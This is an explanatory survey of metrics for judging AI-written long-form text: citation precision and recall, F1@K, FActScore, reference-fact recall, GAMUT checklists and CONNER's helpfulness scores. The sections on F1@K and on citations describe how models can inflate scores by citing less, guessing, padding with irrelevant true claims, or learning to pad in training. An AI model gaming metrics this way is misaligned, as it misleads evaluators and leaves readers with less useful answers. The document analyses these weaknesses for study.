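A model that searches the web may read dozens of pages, and its citations show which page is supposed to support which sentence. An evaluator opens each link to check whether the page exists and supports the sentence. The evaluator also has to look for sentences that are missing a necessary citation. Not every sentence needs one, so *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a model judge decide whether each uncited claim requires a source.

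Two ratios summarize the results:

- citation precision = citations that support the claim they accompany ÷ all citations
- citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims that need a citation

Evaluators differ on the details. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) counts a citation towards precision even if it supports only part of the claim. *Wyvern* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Let f(c, R) be 1 if the pages in the set R together support claim c, and 0 otherwise. A citation r in R counts only if

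f(c, R) = 1, and either f(c, {r}) = 1 or f(c, R without r) = 0.

A citation gets credit only if all the citations for a claim together support it, and that citation either supports the claim by itself or is needed for the others to support it, so an irrelevant page cited alongside a good one gets no credit.

For example, a paragraph might make four claims that need a citation. The first has one citation, which supports it. The second has two, and the claim follows only from both pages together. The third has one, to a page on the right subject that doesn't contain the fact, and the fourth has none. Citation recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, because only the first two claims are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, because three of the four citations support their claims, either alone or together. Deleting the bad citation would raise precision to 1.0 and leave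 recall at 0.5, so a model can improve its precision by citing less.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) adds a measure called citation thoroughness, the share of all possible accurate citations that a text includes. In its worked example, four of the text's seven citations are accurate, but the sources would have allowed ten accurate citations, so thoroughness is 4 ÷ 10. A text therefore scores lower if it cites only one of three pages that support a statement, which matters more for a review of the evidence than for a short answer.

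### Citations in long research reports

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote research reports with links. Their program pairs each link with the sentences it seems to cover and opens the page. A model then judges whether the page covers the same subject as the sentence and whether it supports the sentence's factual claims. The table gives results for seven of the models.

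| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only checks that a link works, or skims the page to see whether it is relevant, will therefore miss most of the failures. The last column measures faithfulness to the cited page, although Onweller and colleagues call it factual accuracy.

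The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. It tests each page separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both. When a passage ends with a link, the program also applies that link to the earlier sentences that have none, though it may not have been intended to cover all of them. The samples also seem small. Onweller and colleagues drew on 130 research questions, but each model's rate of producing a cited report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per model.

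Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of citations that supported their sentences fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant more than 92% of the time. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have read too many. The page-by-page check may explain part of the drop, since a report that uses more pages probably has more sentences that combine them, but it is unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.4's fall to 17%.

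### The European Broadcasting Union and BBC study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used human judges. In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 public media organizations in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. Each question began with a request to use the journalist's own organization's reporting where possible. The journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing (adding a slant that the source lacks).

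The headline figure of 45% is the share of answers with a significant problem under at least one of the five headings, not the share that were false. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and significant sourcing problems affected 31%. Counting minor problems too, 81% of answers had at least one.

The sourcing category includes answers with no source as well as claims that the cited source doesn't support. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to a satirical Radio France program and linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper. The video contained none of the information in the answer.

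Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the 45% would be about 34%.

The journalists knew their organizations' reporting well, which made them good judges of whether an answer misrepresented it. But the broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, since the same report calls for publishers to have more control over how assistants use their work. The results also go out of date quickly. The 45% figure is for the free assistants of mid-2025, which have since moved to newer models. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. The EBU and its members want to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*,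 a project page from the German broadcaster DW.

### Citations on text written from memory

Faithfulness can't be checked in a text written from memory, because there is no source to compare it with. If an evaluator asked the model to add citations afterwards, checking them would mainly test whether the model can find a page that agrees with what it wrote.

A citation doesn't prove that a sentence came from the cited document, even when the model was given that document. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a test in which models answered scientific questions from a set of retrieved documents, some of them irrelevant. GPT-5.5 was good at identifying the relevant documents, but the details of its answers typically came from its training. Such answers can be correct, and they scored well on the official leaderboard, but a reader who opens the cited paper may not find the details there.

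A model's grounding score is also a poor guide to what it knows without documents. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on FACTS Grounding and 30.7% on FACTS Parametric, the closed-book quiz in the same suite. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on grounding and 57.1% on the quiz. Someone using grounding scores to choose between the two for writing an encyclopedia from memory would pick Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though it answered far fewer quiz questions correctly.

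## Scoring accuracy and coverage together

After judging every claim in a text, the evaluator has to combine the verdicts into a score. Factual precision alone is a poor score, because a model can raise it by writing less. Suppose two models write about Michio Sugeno. Answer A contains 20 claims, of which the evidence supports 14, refutes 1 and leaves 5 undecided. Answer B contains 5 claims, all supported. Precision is 0.70 for A and 1.0 for B, although A gives the reader almost three times as many supported claims.

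### F1@K

The usual remedy is F1@K, a score introduced with SAFE. If a text has *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

- precision: P = S / T
- recall at K: R = min(1, S / K)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

*K* is the number of supported claims a text needs for full recall. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average.

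| Answer | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 | Recall at 10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 14 of 20 claims supported | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| B: 5 of 5 claims supported | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A leads B by 0.30 at K = 20 and by 0.16 at K = 10, but B is slightly ahead at K = 7. The choice of K can therefore decide which model wins a published comparison.

Song and colleagues set K for each kind of text to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. K was 32 for LongFact prompts, 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead. With either rule, a model's score depends partly on how much the other models wrote.

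Liu and colleagues, who built VeriFact, object that using a single K for all questions can misrepresent coverage. A complete answer to a simple question may contain fewer than K claims, while an answer to a complex question may reach K and still omit most of the important facts. Recall at K also counts supported claims regardless of which facts they state, so fourteen about Sugeno's conference appearances would earn the same recall as fourteen about his life and work.

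### What F1@K rewards

F1@K rewards longer answers up to a point. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5. One wrote about 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0 on average, while the other wrote about 9 and scored 43.5, a lower score that they attribute to lower recall. They consider it debatable whether longer answers should always be preferred.

The score can also reward guessing. As long as a text has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

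F1@K = 2S / (T + K).

Adding one more claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than S / (T + K), which is half the current score. Answer A scores 0.70 at K = 20, so any claim with a better than 35% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. Once a text has K supported claims, recall cannot rise, so another claim helps only if its chance of being supported is higher than the text's precision.

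Padding raises the score even more than guessing does, because obvious statements are nearly always supported. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant claims to Answer A, such as facts about the geography of Japan, the evidence supports 24 of 30 claims. Precision rises to 0.80, recall at 20 to 1.0, and F1@20 from 0.70 to 0.89, although the reader has learned nothing more about Sugeno.

A formula for training models, from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), includes a separate term for relevance:

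reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ · B.

The first term is close to precision. The second rewards detail, with each further supported claim adding less than the one before. *B* is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one written by a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of the last two terms. Irrelevant true claims increase the first two terms for Answer A, so only the judge's preference can count against padding. Models can learn to pad during training, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) concludes that the training rewards it compared give credit for length, format or brevity rather than factuality.

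F1@K also depends on how the evaluator treats undecided claims. In the calculations above, A's five undecided claims count against it just as the refuted one does. If the evaluator drops them, precision rises from 0.70 to 14/15, or 0.93, and F1@20 rises to 0.80.

The choice of whether to count undecided claims can matter even more with real texts. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, 55% were supported, 3% were contradicted and 42% were undecided. Precision is therefore 0.55 if the undecided claims are counted and 0.95 if they are left out.

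The order of averaging can also change the score. The mean of the two F1@20 scores for A and B is 0.55, but combining their mean precision (0.85) and mean recall (0.475) gives 0.61. Song and colleagues average the scores of individual answers, whereas Liu and colleagues report F1 scores calculated from averaged precision and recall.

### FActScore's length penalty

FActScore is factual precision averaged over the biographies that a model writes, excluding refusals. A model can therefore raise its score by refusing to write about obscure people, or by stating only a few facts that are likely to be correct. Min and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend reporting the share of prompts answered and the average number of facts per biography alongside the score.

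Their software also applies a length penalty, which lowers the score of any text with fewer than 10 facts, or about two sentences, according to its instructions (Min, 2023). Users can change this threshold or turn the penalty off, and the program reports the score with and without it. The penalty would lower Answer B's perfect score because it has only five claims, but it would not affect Answer A.

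The penalty discourages one-line answers but doesn't measure coverage, since it treats a text with 11 facts the same as one with 60. Min expects the penalty to change the ranking of models only if some of them always write very short texts.

The penalty doesn't capture how much more detail Vicuna 13B gave than Alpaca 65B, two models from 2023. Alpaca had a FActScore of 55.6% and wrote an average of 17 facts per biography, while Vicuna had a score of 46.6% and wrote 51. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 10 supported facts per biography for Alpaca and 24 for Vicuna. Vicuna's biographies also contained about 27 unsupported facts, compared with 8 in Alpaca's, and it declined to write biographies for 23% of the people. FActScore ranks Alpaca higher, but a score that rewards detail could favor Vicuna.

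Counting the claims in a text can't show whether an important one is missing. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England whose claims are accurate. It calls her queen and describes how she lost her place in the line of succession, but doesn't explain how she regained it. To detect this gap, an evaluator needs a list of the facts that the biography should contain.

### Coverage against reference facts

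FactRBench, which Liu and colleagues released with VeriFact in 2025, provides such lists for 1,096 questions. Of these, 649 come from FactBench's real chatbot conversations and 447 from Reddit forums where people answer questions about science, history, engineering and economics.

For the FactBench questions, Liu and colleagues generated answers with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. They extracted the claims and checked them against evidence with VeriFact, then used the supported ones as reference facts. For the Reddit questions, they extracted the reference facts from an average of 2.8 popular human-written answers per question. Recall is the share of reference facts that a new answer states or implies, as judged by another model.

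The table shows results for five of the 12 models tested. An asterisk marks models whose recall on the FactBench questions may be too high because some of the reference facts came from their own answers.

| Model | Precision, FactBench | Recall, FactBench | Precision, Reddit | Recall, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o* | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash* | 85.5% | 70.7% | 79.5% | 17.5% |
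| Mistral-123B | 85.2% | 67.3% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-24B | 83.6% | 61.5% | 75.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 54.3% | 55.4% | 12.7% |

GPT-4o's recall falls from 77% on the FactBench questions to 17% on the Reddit ones, while its precision falls by only four points. GPT-4o helped supply the reference facts for the FactBench questions, but this can explain only part of the drop, because Mistral-123B supplied none and its recall fell almost as much. Liu and colleagues suggest that answers written by people are more varied than those written by models. The questions also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the reference facts.

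The Reddit lists combine several people's answers, so each of those answers would probably have low recall on its own. If three answers had the same number of facts and none in common, each would cover only a third of the list. A recall of 17% therefore does not mean that the model's answer is missing 83% of what the person needed to know. Scoring each human answer against the others would give a useful baseline.

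Reference facts catch incomplete answers that precision misses. One Reddit question asked why English was not the official language of the United States, which was true at the time. Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, but didn't explain why. The answer had 100% precision and 34% recall.

### Weighting facts by importance

FactRBench gives every reference fact the same weight, so omitting Sugeno's best-known method would lower the score no more than omitting a minor committee post. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) weights the facts by importance.

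Their program retrieves documents for the prompt, extracts facts from them and removes duplicates. A model judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the subject. The importance of fact *f*, with relevance *r* and salience *s*, is

imp(f) = α (r − 1)/4 + β (s − 1)/4,

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. The weighted recall is

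weighted recall = Σ imp(f) · c(f) / Σ imp(f),

where *c(f)* is 1 if the text covers the fact and 0 if it does not. Suppose a list for Sugeno has four facts with these ratings, and α and β are both 1:

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control method he helped develop | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| The award he received in 2010 | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| The university where he taught | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
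| A committee he served on | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

A text that covers only the method and the award has an ordinary recall of 0.50 and a weighted recall of 0.74 (3.50 ÷ 4.75). A text that covers only the university and the committee has the same ordinary recall but a weighted recall of 0.26.

The formula may partly count the same quality twice by using both salience and relevance. Jafari and colleagues define salience as independent of any particular document's phrasing, but they ask the judge to rate something close to relevance: how important each statement is for answering the request, compared with the other statements supplied.

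The six models tested were all small or cheap: two Llama 3.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table gives the lowest and highest results among them, before weighting. LongForm consists of requests that a model wrote to fit existing documents.

| Prompts | Reference facts per prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 11.4 | 6.3–14.1% | 3.0–10.9% |
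| LongFact | 7.4 | 28.6–38.6% | 30.3–44.4% |
| LongForm | 10.2 | 20.1–33.4% | 4.4–8.5% |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. This holds for all six models on biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six have higher recall than precision.

They also tested recall against only the most important fact, the top five, and the full list. The models covered a few very important facts relatively well but were less reliable on the full list. This pattern is probably more informative than the exact percentages, though it might differ for newer or larger models.

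Jafari and colleagues report biography precision of 6% to 14% across the models they tested, which is probably too low. Their prompts used the same 183 people as FActScore, and ChatGPT scored 58% on them when human annotators checked its facts against Wikipedia. Song and colleagues, who ran a separate search for each claim, gave GPT-4o an F1@K of 56.7 on biographies.

The most likely explanation is that Jafari and colleagues checked the claims against too little evidence. They used only the documents retrieved for the original prompt and did not run a new search for each claim. Those documents yielded about 11 reference facts per person, while the biographies contained 2.5 to 3.3 times as many claims. If the documents held little beyond the reference facts, even a biography with no errors would have had a precision of only about 30% to 40%. Most of the failed claims were unsupported by the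 documents rather than contradicted by them.

The recall figures have a similar problem. A recall of 10.9% means that the best model covered about one of the 11 facts on a typical person. The model that extracts the reference facts is instructed to look for "something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements. The lists therefore probably contain many obscure details and leave out basic ones, such as a person's profession, that any short biography would mention.

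### GAMUT's checklists

A list of required facts doesn't suit every question. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, two good answers may name entirely different dishes. Liu and colleagues removed very open questions from FactRBench, such as one asking for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because no list of reference facts could be complete for them.

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, designed a benchmark called GAMUT to handle such questions. They describe the content of a good answer with five types of item:

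- **Simple knowledge** is a single fact, such as the name of a dish.
- **A strict list** is a set in which every item is required, such as the core ingredients of the dish.
- **A flexible list** is a set of acceptable options, of which the answer needs only some.
- **A process** is a series of steps whose order matters.
- **A relationship** is a connection or contrast, such as how one option compares with another.

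Each item belongs to one of three importance tiers. "Answer-critical" items are essential, "valuable" ones improve the answer, and "context" covers helpful background.

Fixed rules then turn the items into checks that a model judge can mark one at a time. A single fact becomes one check, and a strict list becomes one check per entry. If an answer-critical list has seven acceptable dishes, the rules produce one answer-critical check for naming at least two of them and seven valuable checks, one for each dish, so naming more than two earns extra credit. Naming a dish that is not on the list does not affect the score.

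A process has one check for each step and another for the order. An explanation of how Sugeno's method produces a control signal might need three steps. The controller measures how well the current readings fit each rule, calculates each rule's output from its linear equation, and averages the outputs, giving more weight to the rules that fit best. An answer that described all three steps in the wrong order would pass the three step checks but fail the order check, a mistake that could not be found by scoring the answer against a simple list of facts.

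The judge marks each check as met, partly met, missed or contradicted. Naming the right genus of a plant but not the species, for example, partly meets a check. The score for one tier is

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C),

where *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* now stand for the numbers of checks met, partly met, missed and contradicted. An answer with 6 met, 2 partly met, 1 missed and 1 contradicted scores (6 + 1 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 1 + 2), or 0.45. If the answer had left out the contradicted point instead of getting it wrong, it would score 0.70. The final score is a weighted average of the three tiers, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

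This formula discourages guessing much more than F1@K does. Suppose a model's answer scores 0.70, with two checks missed and none contradicted. A correct guess at one of the missed points would raise the score to 0.80, and a wrong guess that contradicted the check would lower it to 0.45. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the model has at least a 71% chance of being right. For Answer A, which had the same score under F1@20, the threshold was 35%. Some quizzes penalize wrong short answers in a similar way.

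Padding doesn't raise a GAMUT score either, because irrelevant facts don't meet any checks. But a false statement lowers the score only if it contradicts a check, so an answer could meet every check, include several invented details on other points and still get a perfect score. Evaluators therefore need to measure factual precision separately.

### GAMUT's results, with and without images

GAMUT has 1,813 questions, each about a photograph. About 80% of the source images were taken with smart glasses, and the object of interest is often small, badly lit or partly hidden. A typical question asks what a dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. A model that doesn't recognize the dish will probably fail most of the checks, even if it could give the recipe correctly when told the dish's name.

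Chen and colleagues therefore made a text-only version that names the subject in the question. They removed the check for identifying the subject and seven questions that still needed the image. The table shows results for six of the 14 models. The last three columns are from the version with images.

| Model | Score with images | Score, text only | Checks met | Checks missed | Checks contradicted |
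|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 73.7% | 55.2% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 59.9% | 45.3% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 66.2% | 52.1% | 30.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 58.5% | 39.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 56.5% | 29.7% | 54.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 17.7% | 14.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

The best score, 58.7%, includes partial credit, penalties and tier weights, so it is not the share of facts covered. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with images even though it met fewer checks, partly because it contradicted fewer than half as many. All 14 models missed far more checks than they contradicted.

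The text-only scores are the better guide to what models can write about a named subject. Removing the images raised scores by anywhere from 7 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 22 for GPT-4o, although Chen and colleagues describe the gain as roughly constant across models. Claude Opus 4.8 also dropped from third place to fifth. The order of the models stays broadly the same, but the image version can mislead when two models have similar scores.

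### Who decides what a complete answer contains

Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted GAMUT's questions and checklists, served as the main judge, and ranked first among the 14 models evaluated. To test for favoritism, Chen and colleagues had two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-VL 235B, judge all the answers again. Both put Gemini 3.1 Pro first, and Claude's ranking of all 14 models was identical to the original.

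This is good evidence that the main judge did not favor its own answers. It doesn't rule out bias in the checklists, because all three judges used the same ones. If Gemini models tend to select the same facts, their answers will match a checklist that one of them drafted. The top three models in the text-only version are all Gemini models, which could reflect better answers, a favorable checklist or both. Having a different model draft new checklists for a sample of the questions would help separate these explanations.

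People reviewed the checklists, and 94% of the checks cite a web page. But Chen and colleagues found that a general pool of annotators could not improve on the model's drafts, so a small in-house team revised them. Reviewers can easily remove a false or trivial check, but they have a harder time noticing that an important fact is missing, because they would have to know it already or find it themselves.

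FactRBench combines answers from four models to build its list of facts, which makes the list less dependent on any one model. An evaluator could also leave out a model's own contributions when scoring that model. Even then, a fact that all four models omitted would be missing from the list, and a new model that included it would get no credit for it. This is a form of availability bias. Lists based on human answers can include facts that models tend to omit, but they also depend on who answered and how much they wrote.

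The right list of facts to cover also depends on the reader. A student learning about fuzzy control needs the steps of Sugeno's method, but a historian of Japanese engineering might want the positions he held, his collaborators and the dates. The same paragraph could cover most of one list and little of the other, while its accuracy score stayed the same. An evaluator who reports a coverage score should therefore publish the list and describe the intended reader.

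## Measuring whether the knowledge is useful

A paragraph about Michio Sugeno can be accurate and cover most of the facts on an evaluator's list, yet be of no use to the person who asked for it. "Useful" can mean that the text answers the reader's question, tells the reader something new, or improves what the reader does next, such as solving an exercise on fuzzy control. A sentence naming the winner of the 2010 award answers the question of who won, but a biographer who already knows this learns nothing from it. A student can learn something new from an explanation of Sugeno's method and still fail the exercise. Each meaning needs its own test, and researchers began with tests in which the reader was another language model.

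### Text written to help a model

In 2021, Liu and colleagues introduced generated-knowledge prompting. They had GPT-3 write background statements, then gave them to T5, a Google model that had not been trained on the questions, to help it answer. T5's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 72.5% on questions about everyday numbers, from 39.9% to 47.3% on general common sense, and from 44.9% to 55.0% on school science.

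A statement can help without containing the answer. Asked whether golfers try to score more points than their opponents, one model was almost certain they do, but it changed its answer after reading "The player with the lowest score wins." Irrelevant text can lower accuracy. When Liu and colleagues used random sentences from GPT-3, accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 39.9% to 21.8%.

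Two researchers also read a sample of the statements that had corrected or spoiled an answer. Of those that corrected an answer and that the researchers considered helpful, 95% were factual. Of those that spoiled an answer and that they considered harmful, 86% were not factual. Accuracy and usefulness should be closely linked when the answer follows directly from one short statement, but an inaccurate statement can sometimes help. One statement called a tripod a kind of easel, which isn't quite right, but it led the model to answer correctly that an easel can have three legs.

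In GenRead, a method by Yu and colleagues, one model writes whole documents and a reader model uses them to answer a question. When InstructGPT did both steps, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 28.0% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The model received no new information, so the gain came from writing out what it had already learned in training. Accuracy was almost the same, 28.8%, when pages found with Google replaced the generated documents.

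Yu and colleagues then looked at questions for which both the retrieved and the generated documents contained the right answer. A trained reader model was still 0.9 to 6.6 points more accurate with the best generated documents, depending on the question set. Text written for a question can make the answer easier to find. When the question was which city had Zeus as its patron god, for example, the retrieved passage mentioned a sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia in a sentence about the ancient games, while the generated document stated outright that Zeus was the city's patron.

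### How CONNER scores a text

These experiments show whether a text helped, but not which of its qualities helped. *Beyond Factuality* (Chen et al., 2023) introduced a framework called CONNER to investigate this. It scores four properties of the text (factuality, relevance, coherence and informativeness) and two effects on a model that reads it (helpfulness and validity). Existing models calculate each score on a scale from 0 to 1.

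To measure factuality, the program retrieves evidence for each sentence and uses an entailment model to compare the two:

factuality = minᵢ maxⱼ NLI(sᵢ, eᵢⱼ),

where *sᵢ* is a sentence, *eᵢⱼ* is a passage of evidence for it, and NLI is the probability that the passage entails the sentence. The formula takes the best evidence for each sentence and then the worst sentence in the text, so one unsupported sentence is enough to give a text a low score. Evaluators can use the mean instead if they want to be more tolerant. The same comparison also shows how much of the text is undecided or refuted.

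Relevance is a search-ranking model's score for how well the text matches the question. The model was trained on people's ratings of Bing search results. A text can match the question closely and still give the wrong answer.

CONNER measures coherence both between and within sentences. A model trained to recognize well-ordered text rates how well the sentences fit together. For individual sentences, CONNER averages 1 ÷ perplexity, where perplexity measures how unpredictable the words are to the language model GPT-Neo.

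Informativeness measures how unexpected the text is to GPT-Neo when it has seen the question:

informativeness = 1 − exp[(1/M) Σₜ ln P(kₜ | k₁ … kₜ₋₁, q)],

where *q* is the question and *k₁* to *k_M* are the tokens of the text. The exponential is a kind of average of the probabilities that GPT-Neo gives to the tokens. If that average is 0.25, informativeness is 0.75. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of the United States. "Washington" scores low because the model expects it, and "Chicago" scores high because it does not. The wrong answer therefore counts as more informative. The formula also works against sentence coherence, because 1 ÷ perplexity is the same kind of average. A text with very predictable wording will tend to do well on sentence coherence and badly on informativeness.

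Helpfulness compares the text with randomly chosen texts:

helpfulness = max(0, 1 − L(q, k, a) / mean L(q, k⁻, a)).

In this formula, *a* is the correct answer, *k* is the text and *k⁻* is a random, irrelevant text. *L* is the reading model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Suppose the question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The loss on "Michio Sugeno" is 0.9 after the model reads the paragraph about him, and averages 1.5 after it reads random texts. Helpfulness is then 1 − 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 0.4. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the answer's probability, that probability rose from about 22% to 41%. A text would score 1 if it raised the probability to 100%, and 0 if it were no better than the random texts.

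Random text may be too weak a baseline. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, random sentences badly hurt accuracy, so a model could do better with a given text than with random text and still do worse than with no text. Comparing the loss with and without the text would reveal this.

Validity measures whether the model's answer after reading is correct. For short answers, an entailment model checks whether the reference answer implies the model's answer, so that "PRC" can match "China". Conversational replies have no single reference answer, so the entailment model checks whether retrieved evidence supports them.

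### Results on Natural Questions

Chen and colleagues tested CONNER on 500 questions from Natural Questions. They compared text from three language models with Wikipedia passages found by DPR, a retrieval system trained on question-answering data that included Natural Questions. The model they call ChatGPT is text-davinci-003, which is related to the chatbot. LLaMA, one of the three models, was also used to answer the questions from the text provided. The table gives results for text the models wrote without examples in the prompt.

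| Source of the text | Factually consistent | Refuted | Relevance | Paragraph coherence | Informativeness | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages (DPR) | 97.8% | 0.0% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 36.9% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 2.8% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 43.4% |
| LLaMA | 94.2% | 1.0% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 42.0% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 13.8% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 32.5% |

The retrieved passages were 14 points more consistent with the evidence than ChatGPT's text, but led to valid answers 6.5 points less often. When the prompts included examples, the passages also scored lower for helpfulness, at 0.12 compared with 0.20 for ChatGPT's text and 0.25 for LLaMA's. FLAN-T5's text scored 0, which means it was no better than random texts. LLaMA's own style of writing may have been easier for it to use, but that can't explain why ChatGPT's text led to the most valid answers.

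Chen and colleagues conclude that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes.

### Do small errors matter less than relevance?

The comparison between retrieval and generation supports part of this conclusion. The retrieved passages were almost free of errors but led to worse answers than the generated text, which had more errors, so factuality alone is a poor basis for choosing between the two. Relevance may plausibly explain ChatGPT's lead over DPR, but it doesn't explain LLaMA's. LLaMA's text scored slightly lower on relevance than the retrieved passages, yet it led to a share of valid answers that was five points higher.

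The conclusion is weaker in the second test, which used conversations where one speaker draws on Wikipedia. The retrieved passages were almost irrelevant, scoring 0.09 for relevance compared with 0.53 for ChatGPT's text. Yet 61.5% of the replies based on them were valid, compared with 59.8% for ChatGPT and 63.5% for LLaMA. A likely reason is that replies in this test only had to be true to count as valid, even if they were about the wrong subject.

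Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly each property of a text was associated with the validity of the answer on Natural Questions, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. An asterisk marks correlations unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05).

| Texts compared | Factuality and valid answers | Relevance and valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 0.04 | 0.19* |
| Text from all three models | 0.15* | −0.02 |
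| ChatGPT only | 0.22* | 0.13* |
| LLaMA only | 0.09* | 0.07 |
| FLAN-T5 only | 0.23* | −0.16* |

Among the retrieved passages, relevance was correlated with valid answers but factuality was not. Nearly all of these passages were factual, though, so a correlation with factuality would have been hard to detect. In the combined text from the three models, factuality was the only measured property significantly correlated with valid answers. In the conversations, the correlations for model-written text were 0.24 for factuality, which was significant, and 0.09 for relevance, which was not.

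All of these correlations are weak, and relevance did correlate significantly and positively for ChatGPT alone. Still, the results suggest that the headline finding applies to the choice between retrieving a text and generating one, and that factuality better predicts which of two generated texts will lead to a correct answer.

A quiz also hides errors that could matter to a reader. When asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA produced a passage that correctly named Billy Hill, and its mistakes about less important details did not affect the answer. FLAN-T5 credited Irving Berlin, so its answer was wrong. LLaMA's mistakes were harmless only because the question was about the songwriter. They would have misled someone reading the passage for the song's history, and an encyclopedia's writers can't know which detail a reader will need.

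A higher helpfulness score also doesn't guarantee many more correct answers. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT write five texts for each question and picked the one with the highest weighted sum of factuality, relevance, coherence and informativeness. Helpfulness rose from 0.146 to 0.209, but valid answers rose only from 43.5% to 44.3%, about four more questions in 500. The correct answer can become more likely and still be less likely than a wrong one.

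The percentages are out of date because the models are from 2023 or earlier, and current ones make fewer errors of the kind that FLAN-T5 made.

### Knowledge that is new to the reader

Informativeness was CONNER's least successful measure. Three annotators rated how much new information each text gave them, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the automatic score (0.17 to 0.35, depending on the source of the text). For the other five measures, the correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences between the model's knowledge and people's. For example, GPT-Neo might assign a low probability to a statement about fuzzy control that any engineer would consider obvious.

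Testing readers before and after they see the text avoids this problem. For example, *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) defines knowledge gain as a person's score on a set of political questions after talking with a chatbot, minus their score before. The gain needs to be compared with what the person would have learned another way, and several experiments have used a search engine as the comparison.

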